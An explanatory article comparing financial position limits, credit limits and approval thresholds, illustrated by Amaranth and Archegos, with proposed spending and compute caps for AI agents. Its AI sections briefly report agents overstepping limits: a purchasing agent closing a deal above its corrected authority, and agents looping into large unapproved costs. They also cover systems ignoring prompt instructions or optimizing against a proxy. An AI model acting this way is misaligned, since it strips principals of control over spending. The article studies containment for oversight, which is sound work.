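# Trading limits, credit limits and spending authority as precedents for AI resource caps

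## What are these limits, and what would an AI resource cap be?

Trading limits, credit limits and spending authority are ceilings on what a person or a program may do with somebody else's money. Banks, brokers, exchanges, regulators and employers set them. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal, and the person or program that acts for it the agent. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, and the agent often knows more about the work and may lose little if it goes badly. A ceiling lets the principal limit the loss without judging each decision.

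The same problem arises with AI systems that pay invoices, rent computing power and pass work on to other programs. In writing about AI, "agent" usually means a program built around a language model that takes actions through software tools. Such a program is also an agent in the economists' sense whenever it acts for someone. Researchers have begun to propose spending and usage ceilings for these programs, and finance has long experience with such ceilings. An ordinary trade can illustrate most of the terms.

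### One order, three limits

Suppose a trader at a bank wants to buy $5 million of shares in one company. (The figures here are illustrative.) Her order has to stay within three limits.

Her desk has a position limit, a ceiling on how much of one instrument or risk a trader, desk or firm may hold. The desk's limit is $20 million for any one company. It already has a $14 million long position in these shares, which gains when the price rises, and a $4 million short position through a contract on the same shares, which gains when the price falls. Its gross position (long plus short) is $18 million, and its net position (long minus short) is $10 million. The new purchase would raise the gross position to $23 million and the net position to $15 million, so the order would break the limit if it is measured gross but not if it is measured net.

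The $4 million is a notional amount, the face value of the assets that a position refers to. It doesn't reflect how risky the position is, so it can mislead. If the trader instead paid $200,000 for an option, a right to buy $5 million of the shares later at a fixed price, the notional amount would be $5 million, but she could lose no more than $200,000. Exposure is the amount the bank could lose or owe because of positions and commitments it has already taken.

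The bank in this example reaches the stock exchange through an outside broker, which has set the bank a credit limit of $50 million, the most it can owe at any time. The bank already owes $42 million on trades it has not yet paid for. The $5 million order would bring the total to $47 million, which is within the limit. But the bank's other traders have $4 million of orders waiting at the exchange. If the broker counts those too, the total is $51 million and the order fails.

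The last ceiling is an approval threshold. The bank has an authority matrix, a table of which roles may approve which types of commitment and up to what amount. Under this matrix, the trader can buy up to $2 million on her own authority. She can still make a $5 million purchase if the head of the desk approves it.

These ceilings also differ in how firmly they bind. The broker's is a hard limit, which means its software rejects the order and the trader cannot override it. The desk's might be a soft limit, which shows her a warning that she can override. Many real arrangements fall between the two. The Volcker rule, which restricts American banks' trading on their own account, requires limits for each desk that underwrites securities, but lets a desk exceed them only through written procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), someone must review and approve any trade over the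 limit, and any increase in the limit, even a temporary one, needs a demonstrable analysis to support it.

### Whom the limits protect

Legal position limits protect the market. The CFTC, the federal regulator of American futures markets, says they are meant to reduce the threat of manipulation or congestion, especially in the month when futures contracts fall due for delivery. The U.S. Code's *Excessive speculation* section gives the regulator four aims: to curb excessive speculation, deter manipulation, keep enough liquidity for businesses hedging real risks, and avoid disrupting price discovery. These federal limits would not apply to the trader's order because, according to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*, they cover only 25 physically settled commodity contracts and certain instruments linked to them. The bank set her desk's limit, which has the same form as the legal limit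 but is meant to keep the bank from betting too much on one company.

Credit limits protect whoever would bear the loss if a customer failed to pay. A broker that sends a customer's order to an exchange has to make good on the trade if the customer cannot. The market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), therefore requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, in aggregate, for each customer and for the broker itself. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, also lists risks to other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system on its *Market Access Rule* page.

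Limits on spending authority protect an employer from commitments it never meant to make, whether through fraud, carelessness or honest misjudgment. Kansas State University's *Components of the Internal Control Activity* gives the usual principle that authority to approve should match the nature and significance of the transaction. A spending ceiling alone is not enough, because one employee could order the goods, approve the invoice and send the payment, all below the threshold. Organizations therefore also divide these duties among employees. Under Cal State San Bernardino's guidance, no one person controls every aspect of a financial transaction.

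### What an AI resource cap is

An AI resource cap is a ceiling on a measurable quantity that an AI system may use, hold or commit, such as money, compute (time on computer chips) or outstanding obligations. The definition needs all three verbs because a program can use up $100, hold fifty rented servers, or commit its owner to a payment next month without having spent anything yet.

Ye and Tan (2026) formalize the idea in *Agent Contracts*. Each resource *i* has a budget *b<sub>i</sub>* and a running consumption *c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), and *c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ≤ *b<sub>i</sub>* must hold for every resource. Their sample budget allows 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process and vendors bill for), 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and $5 of external cost. The job ends when any one of these runs out, even if the others remain. If the program delegates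 part of its task, the budgets it hands down cannot exceed its own.

The definition leaves open who keeps the count. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes a "delegation budget" with six ceilings that are "non-negotiable by the agent, tracked by infrastructure". Two of them, on compute cost and irreversible effects, are close to resource caps, while others, such as the one on data sensitivity, restrict the kind of action. Muruaga argues that an instruction in a model's prompt is not a control, because the model can ignore it or an attacker can override it. Ye and Tan cite earlier research finding that language models often overshoot a token budget that is only a request, especially when the budget is tight.

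The immediate demand for caps comes from accidents. Ye and Tan describe an engineering team with four cooperating AI agents, two of which got stuck in a loop of clarification requests. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and it cost $47,000. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets.

Some recent designs closely resemble the trader's three ceilings. *Provable Authority* (2026) works through the case of a payment agent that can settle a routine $3,800 invoice alone. Above $5,000 it needs the approval of the manager who delegated the task, and above $25,000 a second person must approve as well. This is an authority matrix in which a program holds the lowest level of authority. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) sets a global token cap and counts against it both the tokens the system has used and those committed to work in progress, much as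 the broker might count orders still waiting at the exchange. These designs are on paper or in prototype, and have nothing like the operating record of their financial counterparts.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the appeal of a number

Caps also interest people who worry about more than unexpected bills. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, because testers can always miss a failure. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure of. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound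 on the probability that it doesn't.

A property proved "relative to the world model" may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a proof covering a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37 percent chance that the property holds.

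The specification is just as hard to get right. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone must first define harm, and whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, none at all, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. A numerical ceiling fits comfortably in level 3, which consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. Their examples include a data center whose specification covers compliance with legal compute caps, and they count chips with a provable throttle or kill switch among the "low-hanging fruit".

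A ceiling is attractive because nobody has to define human values in order to write it, and a machine can check it. Let *S* be what a system has spent, *P* what it has committed but not yet paid, *r* its next request and *C* the cap. The check is *S* + *P* + *r* ≤ *C*. If the total starts at zero, every request has to pass the check, and no payment comes out larger than the amount reserved for it, the total can never exceed *C*. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant: it holds at the start, and every permitted step preserves it. The world model that this requires is little more than a ledger. (A cap on exposure requires more, since what a position could lose depends on prices.)

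Plain arithmetic also avoids the problem of translating more complex rules into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language tends to produce statements with correct syntax but the wrong meaning. Even simple rules must be written carefully, though. Ye and Tan treat a budget as respected while consumption is no greater than the budget, but their table of state changes marks a contract as violated once consumption *reaches* the budget. An agent that uses exactly 100,000 of its 100,000 tokens therefore satisfies the first rule but violates the second.

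The other attraction is that the check need not depend on the AI's intentions. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a forerunner of the 2024 proposal, observed that a proof takes little computation to check, whatever the motives of the system that produced it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to the software layer between a model and the outside world. Moon and Varshney treat the model as a black box that might request any action the interface allows, and prove that the layer enforces its policy for every such request. They call the guarantee "independent of alignment". It assumes that every outside effect passes through that layer, and it does not cover properties such as truthfulness.

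The corresponding weakness of a cap is that it limits how many resources a system uses but not what it uses them for, and an action that uses few resources can still do a great deal of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimizes against the proxy. A cap also doesn't remove value judgments entirely, since someone still has to choose the number.

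The broader program has lowered some of its expectations. The program's best-known effort, which Dalrymple designed, is funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would stop paying for specialized AI development because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann put the £18 million in question into verification tools and judged timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before. That plan gives more weight to narrow properties that engineers can prove, and resource caps are among the narrowest.

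### Five questions for judging a precedent

Whether a given kind of ceiling used in finance would work on an AI system depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What does the limit count? The trader's order passed or failed depending on whether the desk counted gross or net. Banks also write limits in modeled losses, such as value-at-risk and stress loss, and an AI cap could be in dollars, tokens, chip-hours or promises outstanding.

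2. Who does the counting? The trader could report her own position, or a separate department could measure it. The SEC release on GovInfo that introduced the market access rule insists on direct and exclusive control of the checks.

3. Where does the limit act, and when? *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its owner notices during a negotiation lasting several days that he meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit.

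4. Who can raise it? In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent's working authority may shrink and recover as conditions change, but only an explicit decision by the principal can lift the ceiling above it. *Provable Authority* treats a manager's approval as good for one transaction, so the next request faces the old limits again.

5. What happens at a breach? The system might refuse one order, warn someone, or shut the program down and cancel everything it has open. A firm that has not settled this beforehand may have to improvise while the losses mount, as Knight Capital, an American broker, did in 2012 when faulty software flooded the market with its orders. Stopping is not always the safe choice either: Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody should switch off the controller of a self-driving car while the car is moving.

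## Why is there a limit on how much one trader may hold?

A bank or fund scales its internal position limits to what it can afford to lose. A $20 million ceiling like the one on the trader's desk would be trivial for a giant bank and reckless for a small broker. Legal limits protect the market, so regulators and exchanges scale them to the market's size. The trader's wealth doesn't matter, because a fund that could survive losing a huge bet may still be able to set prices for everyone else.

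### Corners and squeezes

The classic way to dictate a price is to corner the market. A futures contract obliges the seller to deliver, and the buyer to take, a set quantity of a commodity in a given month at a price agreed now. Few traders want the goods, and most sellers get out before delivery by buying back the same number of contracts. In a corner, sellers who wait too long have to pay the price dictated by the trader who cornered the market.

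Suppose each wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels, and the warehouses approved for delivery hold 10 million bushels, enough for 2,000 contracts. (The figures are invented.)

1. A trader buys 3,000 contracts at $6 a bushel, which entitle him to 15 million bushels. The sellers own little wheat and expect to buy their contracts back.
2. The delivery month arrives. Other buyers sell their contracts and leave, but he keeps all of his, so the sellers can find nobody else to buy from.
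3. He demands delivery. The sellers round up all 10 million bushels in the warehouses, which settles 2,000 contracts. They still owe him 5 million bushels.
4. There is plenty of wheat elsewhere, but it can't reach the warehouses before the deadline. He offers to cancel the last 1,000 contracts at $9 a bushel, and the sellers have to accept. The extra $3 on 5 million bushels brings him $15 million.
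5. He now owns 10 million bushels that he doesn't want. If he sells them for an average of $5.50, he loses $5 million on them and clears $10 million overall.

Other people lose along with the sellers. A miller who needs wheat that month has to bid against the sellers, and the futures price misleads farmers and bakers who use it as a reference, because it no longer reflects the harvest.

In a squeeze, the milder version, sellers pay inflated prices to get out of their contracts because deliverable supplies are tight, whether or not the trader caused the shortage. If the same trader held 1,800 contracts, the sellers would need nine of every ten bushels in the warehouses to make delivery, and he could still charge them heavily to release them.

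A ceiling of one quarter of the deliverable supply would hold him to 500 contracts, or 2.5 million bushels, which the sellers could normally find. But four traders at the limit, acting together, could still claim every bushel in the warehouses. The ceiling also covers only contracts, so a trader who had already bought 8 million of the 10 million bushels could squeeze the sellers with 500 contracts. They would owe him 2.5 million bushels and could find only 2 million elsewhere. Position limits therefore supplement the ban on manipulation but can't replace it.

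### The American rules

The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 gave the federal government power to limit speculative positions. Congress amended it in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010, and the CFTC read the amendment as requiring it to set limits. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2021), a district court threw out the agency's first attempt, the 2011 rules, because the agency had not shown that the limits were "necessary" or "appropriate". The agency included such findings with the rule it published in January 2021, which forms Part 150 of its regulations.

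The limits are strictest in the spot month, when a contract falls due for delivery. The CFTC sets each spot-month limit at or below 25 percent of estimated deliverable supply. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires the exchanges to provide the estimates, and the agency then states each limit as a fixed number of contracts. The limit for natural gas is 2,000 contracts. The limit for crude oil falls as delivery approaches. FindLaw's *Speculative Position Limit Levels* lists 6,000 contracts three business days before the last day of trading, then 5,000, then 4,000.

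Of the 25 commodity contracts under federal limits, 16 have a limit only in the spot month, according to Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*. The other nine, all agricultural, also have limits in other months, set at 10 percent of open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) up to a threshold and 2.5 percent above it. DLA Piper notes that before 2021 the agency had let the limits become outdated as supply and open interest grew. A limit written as a fixed number must be updated regularly to stay proportionate to the market.

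Companies with a real commercial risk to offset can exceed the limits. A grain company with 5 million bushels in its silos might sell 1,000 of the wheat contracts above, twice the limit, to lock in a price. If the price of wheat falls, the company gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the grain. Banks can also exceed the limits when they take the other side of such a hedge and offset the risk. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a briefing from the futures industry's trade association, explains that the bank needs a written statement from its customer that the trade is a hedge. The CFTC refused to let banks infer this from the customer being a commercial business. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Adopts Final Rule for Position Limits* (2020) lists other exemptions, including some for spread trades (bets on the difference between two prices) and for firms in financial distress.

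A trader who exceeds a limit without an exemption is liable even if he didn't mean to. Penalties vary widely. FIA reports that in September 2025 the exchange operator ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 and made it give up $6,729 in profit for a position that exceeded its exemption within a single day.

The federal limits have changed little recently. CustomsMobile's *Speculative Position Limit Levels*, checked in June 2026, still lists a limit of 2,000 contracts for natural gas. Exchanges adjust their own limits more often. CME Group (2026), for instance, announced new spot-month limits for futures on the cryptocurrency ether, starting with the March 2026 contracts.

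### Whose positions count together

A limit on each trader would achieve little if one person could trade through ten companies. Under the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), a person must add up all positions whose trading he controls, those in which he owns at least a 10 percent interest, and those of anyone with whom he is acting under an "express or implied agreement". An investor who owns a tenth of a firm with 400 wheat contracts must count all 400 along with his own. FIA adds that a person must also combine positions he holds or controls in several accounts or pools with substantially identical trading strategies.

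Owners can be exempt from the ownership test if the two businesses trade independently. The businesses must have separately developed trading systems, share no employees who control trading decisions, and keep each side from learning of the other's trades. Since 2017, CFTC staff have let firms rely on this exemption without filing a notice in advance, so in practice each firm judges its own independence and the regulator questions that judgment afterward. In July 2025, staff extended this relief until the agency writes a new rule.

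The rules on which instruments count toward a limit are less settled than the rules on whose positions count. Since January 2023 the federal limits have covered "economically equivalent" swaps, private contracts whose material terms are identical to those of a listed future. Most of the industry takes this to exclude cash-settled swaps priced from a future that settles by delivery. FIA says that a senior CFTC official took a broader view in 2022, that the industry petitioned for a ruling that December, and that the agency never acted on the petition. Without a ruling, firms have had to choose their own definition.

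### Amaranth

A limit on a trader's position does little if it covers only one of the places where the trader can hold that position, as the hedge fund Amaranth showed in 2006. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructed the episode from millions of trading records. Amaranth had about $8 billion and at times held 100,000 natural gas contracts for a single month, equal to 5 percent of the gas the United States uses in a year.

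Amaranth traded on two exchanges. NYMEX, a regulated futures exchange, capped positions at 1,000 contracts in the last three days of trading, though Amaranth had an exemption that raised its cap to 2,500. For earlier months NYMEX had only an "accountability level" of 12,000 contracts. Exceeding that level triggered a review but was not forbidden. ICE, an electronic exchange, traded swaps that served the same purpose at almost the same prices. ICE had no position limits and was exempt from federal oversight under a provision Congress passed in 2000, known as the Enron loophole.

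NYMEX reviewed Amaranth's positions repeatedly, and several times responded by raising the accountability level. The result of a review depended partly on which contracts officials counted. In June the fund held 46 percent of the open interest in August futures, but only 22 percent when officials included NYMEX options and swaps in both the fund's holdings and the total. They took no action. They had no routine access to data from ICE, so neither percentage measured the fund's share of the whole market.

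On August 8, NYMEX told Amaranth to cut its position in the September contract, where it had sold nearly 50,000 more futures than it had bought. The next day NYMEX warned it not to shift the position into October, but the fund had already begun to do so. By August 11 Amaranth had cut its September position on NYMEX to about 22,000 contracts, and officials said they were comfortable. Meanwhile, the fund had increased its positions in the matching swaps on ICE. By August 29, when the September contract expired, its short position across both exchanges was 104,707 contracts, almost double its size eight days earlier. Brian Hunter, Amaranth's lead energy trader, had noticed the advantage of ICE in April, when he wrote to another trader that "there are no expiration limits like Nymex clearing".

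Amaranth was short in September gas, so it was not attempting a corner. NYMEX worried about the final half hour of trading because it calculated the contract's final price from prices in that period. A trader with a large short position in swaps tied to that price gains if heavy selling pushes the price down. On a position of 100,000 contracts, each one-cent move is worth $10 million.

The fund then lost more than $2 billion on natural gas between late August and mid-September, and had to liquidate its entire portfolio.

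The gap that Amaranth used has since narrowed. In 2024 the CFTC fined a swap dealer $1.5 million for exceeding the federal limit of 2,000 contracts on ICE itself, according to FIA. But a trader's positions still aren't all counted together. For natural gas, FindLaw lists a separate limit of 2,000 contracts for equivalent swaps traded off the exchanges.

### Do the limits reduce price distortion?

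The Senate report is good evidence that a very large trader can distort prices. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed Amaranth for most of an unusually wide gap between winter and summer gas prices. The gap between the March and April 2007 contracts reached nearly $2.50 in July and fell below 60 cents in September, although, according to the subcommittee, supply and demand hardly changed. Its account isn't entirely consistent, because it also attributes the September contract's fall in August to ample gas in storage and fading fears of hurricanes, and concedes that nobody can say precisely how much of that fall Amaranth caused.

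The evidence from August 28 is harder to dismiss. Amaranth sold over 37,000 September contracts on ICE that day, more than 40 percent of the exchange's volume, and the difference between the September and October prices widened to about 35 cents, compared with the typical 7 or 8.

A position limit would not necessarily have prevented the damage. Amaranth built its winter positions months before delivery, and today's federal limit for natural gas applies only in the spot month, so it would not have covered them. This is why the subcommittee wanted closer oversight of every month. The two exchanges, one with a limit and one without, don't provide a natural experiment either, because traders moved freely between them and prices on the two stayed virtually identical until the last half hour of a contract's life.

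Some observers drew the opposite lesson from the collapse, that the market had worked. A reckless fund ruined itself, and traders who thought its prices were wrong made money by betting against it. One of them, the hedge fund Centaurus, sold nearly 12,000 October/September spreads on the last day. A tight limit might have restrained Centaurus too. The subcommittee replied that the correction came too late for utilities and other companies that had bought winter gas at inflated prices over the summer, and that many of them passed the cost on to households. Michael Giberson, in *Amaranth Autopsy*, read the same report as the story of a fund that took chances in 2005 and got lucky. If that is the main lesson, Amaranth's own risk limits were the more important failure.

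Opponents also argue that limits drive away the speculators whom hedgers need as counterparties, and that manipulation is already illegal. The first point has some force, and the statute requires the regulator to preserve liquidity for hedgers. But a limit of a quarter of the deliverable supply still lets a speculator hold a very large position. Manipulation is illegal, but proving it generally requires showing what the trader intended, which is hard, while enforcing a position limit requires only counting what the trader holds. Neither side has conclusive proof, but the case for limits looks strongest close to delivery, where the mechanism is simple arithmetic, and weaker for prices many months away.

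### Market share as a limit on AI systems

Most of the AI caps described so far resemble a bank's internal limits, because they protect the owner from an unexpected bill. A legal position limit restricts one participant's power over the others, which a fixed budget can't reliably do. A company's AI agents might stay within a $1 million budget and still reserve every spare chip at a small data center for the next month, leaving other customers to pay whatever the company asks. Preventing this would require a cap set as a share of available capacity, and someone would have to keep an up-to-date estimate of that capacity. A single cloud provider enforcing the cap would also be unable to see what the same customer held elsewhere, as NYMEX was in 2006.

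The cap would also need aggregation rules. Ye and Tan's rule that an agent cannot hand down more budget than it has stops a program from multiplying its allowance by creating helpers, but it doesn't apply to programs with different owners. Tests of ownership, control and agreement would cover a company that split its purchases among subsidiaries, but not a hundred unrelated customers whose copies of the same model all buy at once. The rule for aggregating accounts with substantially identical strategies comes closest to covering that case, but it applies only where one person holds or controls the accounts.

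## How do lenders limit what a client can owe?

A credit limit caps what a client owes or could come to owe. That amount changes with market prices, so a client can exceed the limit without trading, whereas a trader who stops trading will usually stay within a position limit, which caps the number of contracts held. The broker's $50 million limit in the opening example covered only unpaid trades and waiting orders. A bank that finances a hedge fund's bets for months or years also has to estimate how much it would lose if the fund stopped paying at a bad moment.

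### Exposure today and exposure at the close-out

Banks often finance such bets with a total return swap. The client pays the bank interest plus any fall in the value of certain shares, and the bank pays the client any rise. The bank usually buys the shares as a hedge, so its gain or loss on them offsets what it pays or receives on the swap as their price changes. If the shares fall and the client stops paying, the bank bears the loss.

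Two kinds of collateral protect the bank. Variation margin settles each day's price change. If the shares lose $1 million in value, the client pays the bank $1 million, and if they gain value, the bank pays the client the amount of the gain. Initial margin is a deposit the client makes at the start. It covers price moves between the client's last payment and when the bank finishes closing out, which means ending the swaps and selling the hedge.

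Current exposure is what the client owes today, less the collateral the bank holds. Potential future exposure is an estimate of what the client could owe by the end of the close-out. The bank calculates it at a chosen probability, often 95 percent, which excludes the worst 5 percent of outcomes. In the simplest case, the client has one position, both sides are up to date with variation margin, and potential future exposure equals *dV* − *M*, or zero if that is negative. *V* is the current value of the shares, *M* is the initial margin, and *d* is the largest percentage fall in the share price that the bank's model predicts during the close-out at that probability.

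Suppose a client takes a swap on $100 million of shares and deposits $20 million. The bank's model puts the largest likely fall at 25 percent, and the bank limits the client's potential exposure to $10 million. The shares then rise by 40 percent. (The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.)

| | At the start | After the rise, same deposit | After the rise, deposit reset to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
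| Value of the shares | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Largest likely fall (25%) | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Initial margin | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Potential exposure | 5 | 15 | 7 |

With the same deposit, the client is now $5 million over the limit, although it has made money and hasn't placed a trade. To get back within the limit, it has to deposit another $5 million or cut the position to $120 million.

The bank has already paid the client $40 million in variation margin for the rise. If the shares now fall by 25 percent, to $105 million, the client has to return $35 million. If it can't, the bank keeps the $20 million deposit and loses the other $15 million, even though the shares are worth more than when the swap began.

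The middle column shows static margin, a deposit that stays at the same dollar amount for the life of the swap. The last column shows dynamic margin, which the bank recalculates as prices change.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that UBS has since taken over, lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a committee of the bank's board, which published the findings as Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Credit Suisse (2021) acknowledged the findings in a response issued the same day.

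Until 2019, Archegos deposited 15 to 25 percent on its swaps. That year it asked for better terms, and the bank cut the standard rate to 7.5 percent. The bank had a reason to do so, because Archegos's swaps were then mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it had bought with loans from another part of the bank. Archegos also agreed to a higher rate on any holding that grew large compared with daily trading in the shares. But the bank never applied the higher rate, and by May 2020 the swaps had become, on balance, bets on rising prices, which added to the risk.

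The margin was static, and Archegos's swaps typically ran for two years without a reset. As the shares underlying the swaps rose, the deposits became a smaller percentage of the positions' value. Partly for this reason, the average margin on the swaps was 5.9 percent by September 2020. The bank's technology staff had proposed a $150,000 software change that would have let it recalculate the deposits, but the bank didn't fund it. Archegos would also have had to agree to the new terms.

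Credit Suisse limited its potential exposure to Archegos to $20 million. This limit was far smaller than the portfolio of several billion dollars because potential exposure counts only losses that margin wouldn't cover.

| Date | Potential exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2020 | $0 | $20 million |
| April 10, 2020 | $203 million | $20 million |
| August 24, 2020 | $528 million | $20 million |
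| End of December 2020 | $31 million | $20 million |
| January 27, 2021 | $721 million | $20 million |
| February 17, 2021 | $550 million | $50 million |
| March 5, 2021 | $0.2 million | $50 million |
| March 12, 2021 | $227 million | $50 million |

The bank's records list the breach as awaiting correction for 169 days.

### What the bank did about the breaches

The credit risk department noticed the first large breach within weeks. The bank's policy required the department to approve any trade that would take Archegos over the limit. But the traders didn't check potential exposure before trading and kept adding to the positions.

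The bank often responded by changing the measurement or the limit rather than the positions. It had introduced a new way of calculating potential exposure in January 2020, and early errors had made staff distrust it, so they often investigated or discounted a high number before doing anything about the client. The bank also had a $250 million limit on Archegos's stress loss, calculated by assuming that shares fell 30 percent in developed markets and 45 percent in emerging ones. In July 2020 the stress loss reached $828 million. From September the bank used a milder scenario, with falls of 20 and 30 percent, and Archegos was still over the limit.

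The British subsidiary that held the swaps had its own ceiling of $400 million for a client with Archegos's credit rating. The bank temporarily raised this to $900 million, then moved the swaps to another subsidiary with a ceiling of $800 million, which Archegos immediately exceeded. In early 2021 the bank downgraded Archegos's credit rating. In the same review, it raised Archegos's limit on potential exposure to $50 million, more than double the previous limit, although the guideline for a fund with the new rating was $10 million. When staff drafted the proposal, that exposure was about $46 million, so the higher limit would have ended the breach without reducing the exposure. Three days after a senior risk officer approved the new limit, the exposure was about $517 million.

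A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 and set no deadline. It met again on March 8, 2021, and decided to ask for $250 million more if there was no progress toward dynamic margin by the middle of the following week, but the bank never collected that money. The bank's latest proposal for dynamic margin would have required about $1.3 billion, and the rules it already applied to Archegos's other account would have required $3 billion.

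Staff were afraid of losing the client, which brought in about $16 million in 2020 and was on course for $40 million in 2021. The head of the unit that managed client risk, who had previously handled sales to Archegos, wrote that demanding $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The contract let the bank demand more initial margin on three days' notice, but staff regarded this as a "nuclear" option. Between March 11 and March 19, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in variation margin that it owed, though it could have demanded more initial margin at the same time.

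If breaching a limit leads only to discussion, the limit serves to report exposure, not to restrict it. Archegos was not the only client treated this way. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors counted 180 open breaches caused by new trading or collateral movements, on average 47 days old, and 824 caused by market moves, on average 100 days old. After the default, the bank began to introduce a rule that sends breaches of potential exposure limits to its executive board if they are left uncorrected for five days. The board has more authority, but it still has to decide to act.

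Strictly enforcing the limit in 2020 would probably have reduced the loss, because Archegos would have had to deposit more or shrink a portfolio that was then less than half its later size. But the model's estimates of potential exposure were unreliable. Three weeks before the default, the estimate was about $220,000, so a bank that relied only on that estimate would have had no reason to act that week. An extra $500 million of margin in February explains part of the drop in the estimate. Paul, Weiss also suspected that the model had treated shares in Chinese companies as if they moved like American stock indexes. The severe stress scenario gave a better warning, but its February estimate of $1.4 billion was still only about a quarter of the eventual loss.

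### Positions no lender could add up

Archegos held similar positions at several other banks. It told Credit Suisse that its holdings there were "representative" of its whole portfolio, but refused to answer specific questions about the rest. The law didn't require Archegos to publish its positions, because total return swaps were exempt from public reporting and family offices, firms that manage one family's wealth, were exempt from many of the disclosure rules for hedge funds.

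In February 2021 an analyst at Credit Suisse warned that if one of Archegos's large holdings ran into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". Nobody raised this at the March committee meeting. On March 23, Credit Suisse's share of Archegos's gross exposure was about $27 billion. Two days later, Archegos told its lenders that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left.

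A lender's limit therefore caps what that lender can lose, but not the client's total across lenders. If ten banks each let a client build a $10 billion position, the client can build $100 billion in positions without breaching any bank's limit. Each bank may also underestimate its own exposure, because it may not account for nine other banks selling the same shares when it estimates how far prices could fall in a close-out.

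On March 22, the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced that it would sell $3 billion of new stock, and its share price began to slide. Two days later another large holding, Tencent Music, fell by about 20 percent. Archegos had used up its cash on margin calls from other banks by March 25, when Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion. Archegos couldn't pay, and Credit Suisse began to close out their swaps the next morning.

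The banks lost about $10 billion in total, according to the *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British banking supervisor. The losses were very uneven, and Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported no material loss. One likely reason is that some banks had demanded more margin. Risk.net's *Credit Suisse held just 10% margin against Archegos book* reported that Credit Suisse had let Archegos bet ten times its deposit, compared with four or five times at Goldman. The Credit Suisse margin figure came from an unnamed source.

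Three regulators announced findings in July 2023. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined two of the bank's British subsidiaries £87 million and concluded that they had not responded adequately to breaches of either kind of limit. It also criticized them for continuing to use a key risk measure that their own staff considered unreliable. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board (2023) fined UBS, the bank's new owner, $268.5 million for "unsafe and unsound" management of credit risk. The Board wrote in its order, quoted in Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse’s Archegos failures*, that staff had repeatedly warned several levels of management. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, concluded in *Archegos* (2023) that the bank had "seriously and systematically violated financial market law", and opened proceedings against a former manager. The American order appears to have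 ended in May 2026, judging by the headline of RegAlert's *Federal Reserve Board Terminates Enforcement Actions with UBS and Credit Suisse Entities* (2026).

### When closing out adds to the loss

Strict enforcement can itself cause losses, because selling a large position drives the share price down. A close-out protects the lender only if it can sell the shares near their current price. Some of Archegos's largest holdings at Credit Suisse equaled three to seven days of all trading in those shares, and other banks had more to sell.

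Archegos made this argument on March 25, when it asked its lenders to hold off while it sold its positions gradually. They refused. The next day Goldman organized several large block sales. Credit Suisse took part, and sold just over $3 billion of shares in total that day. Over the weekend, the banks discussed a coordinated sale in which an independent party would control the pace. Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura agreed to a version of this, but Goldman, Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley declined.

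The lenders might have lost less as a group by selling slowly, but each had a reason to sell before the others. The three that agreed to coordinate lost about $9.2 billion together. Of the three that declined, Morgan Stanley lost about $1 billion and the other two lost little. Selling early may not explain their smaller losses, since they may also have held more margin. It is also unknown whether a slower sale would have raised more money, because prices could have kept falling.

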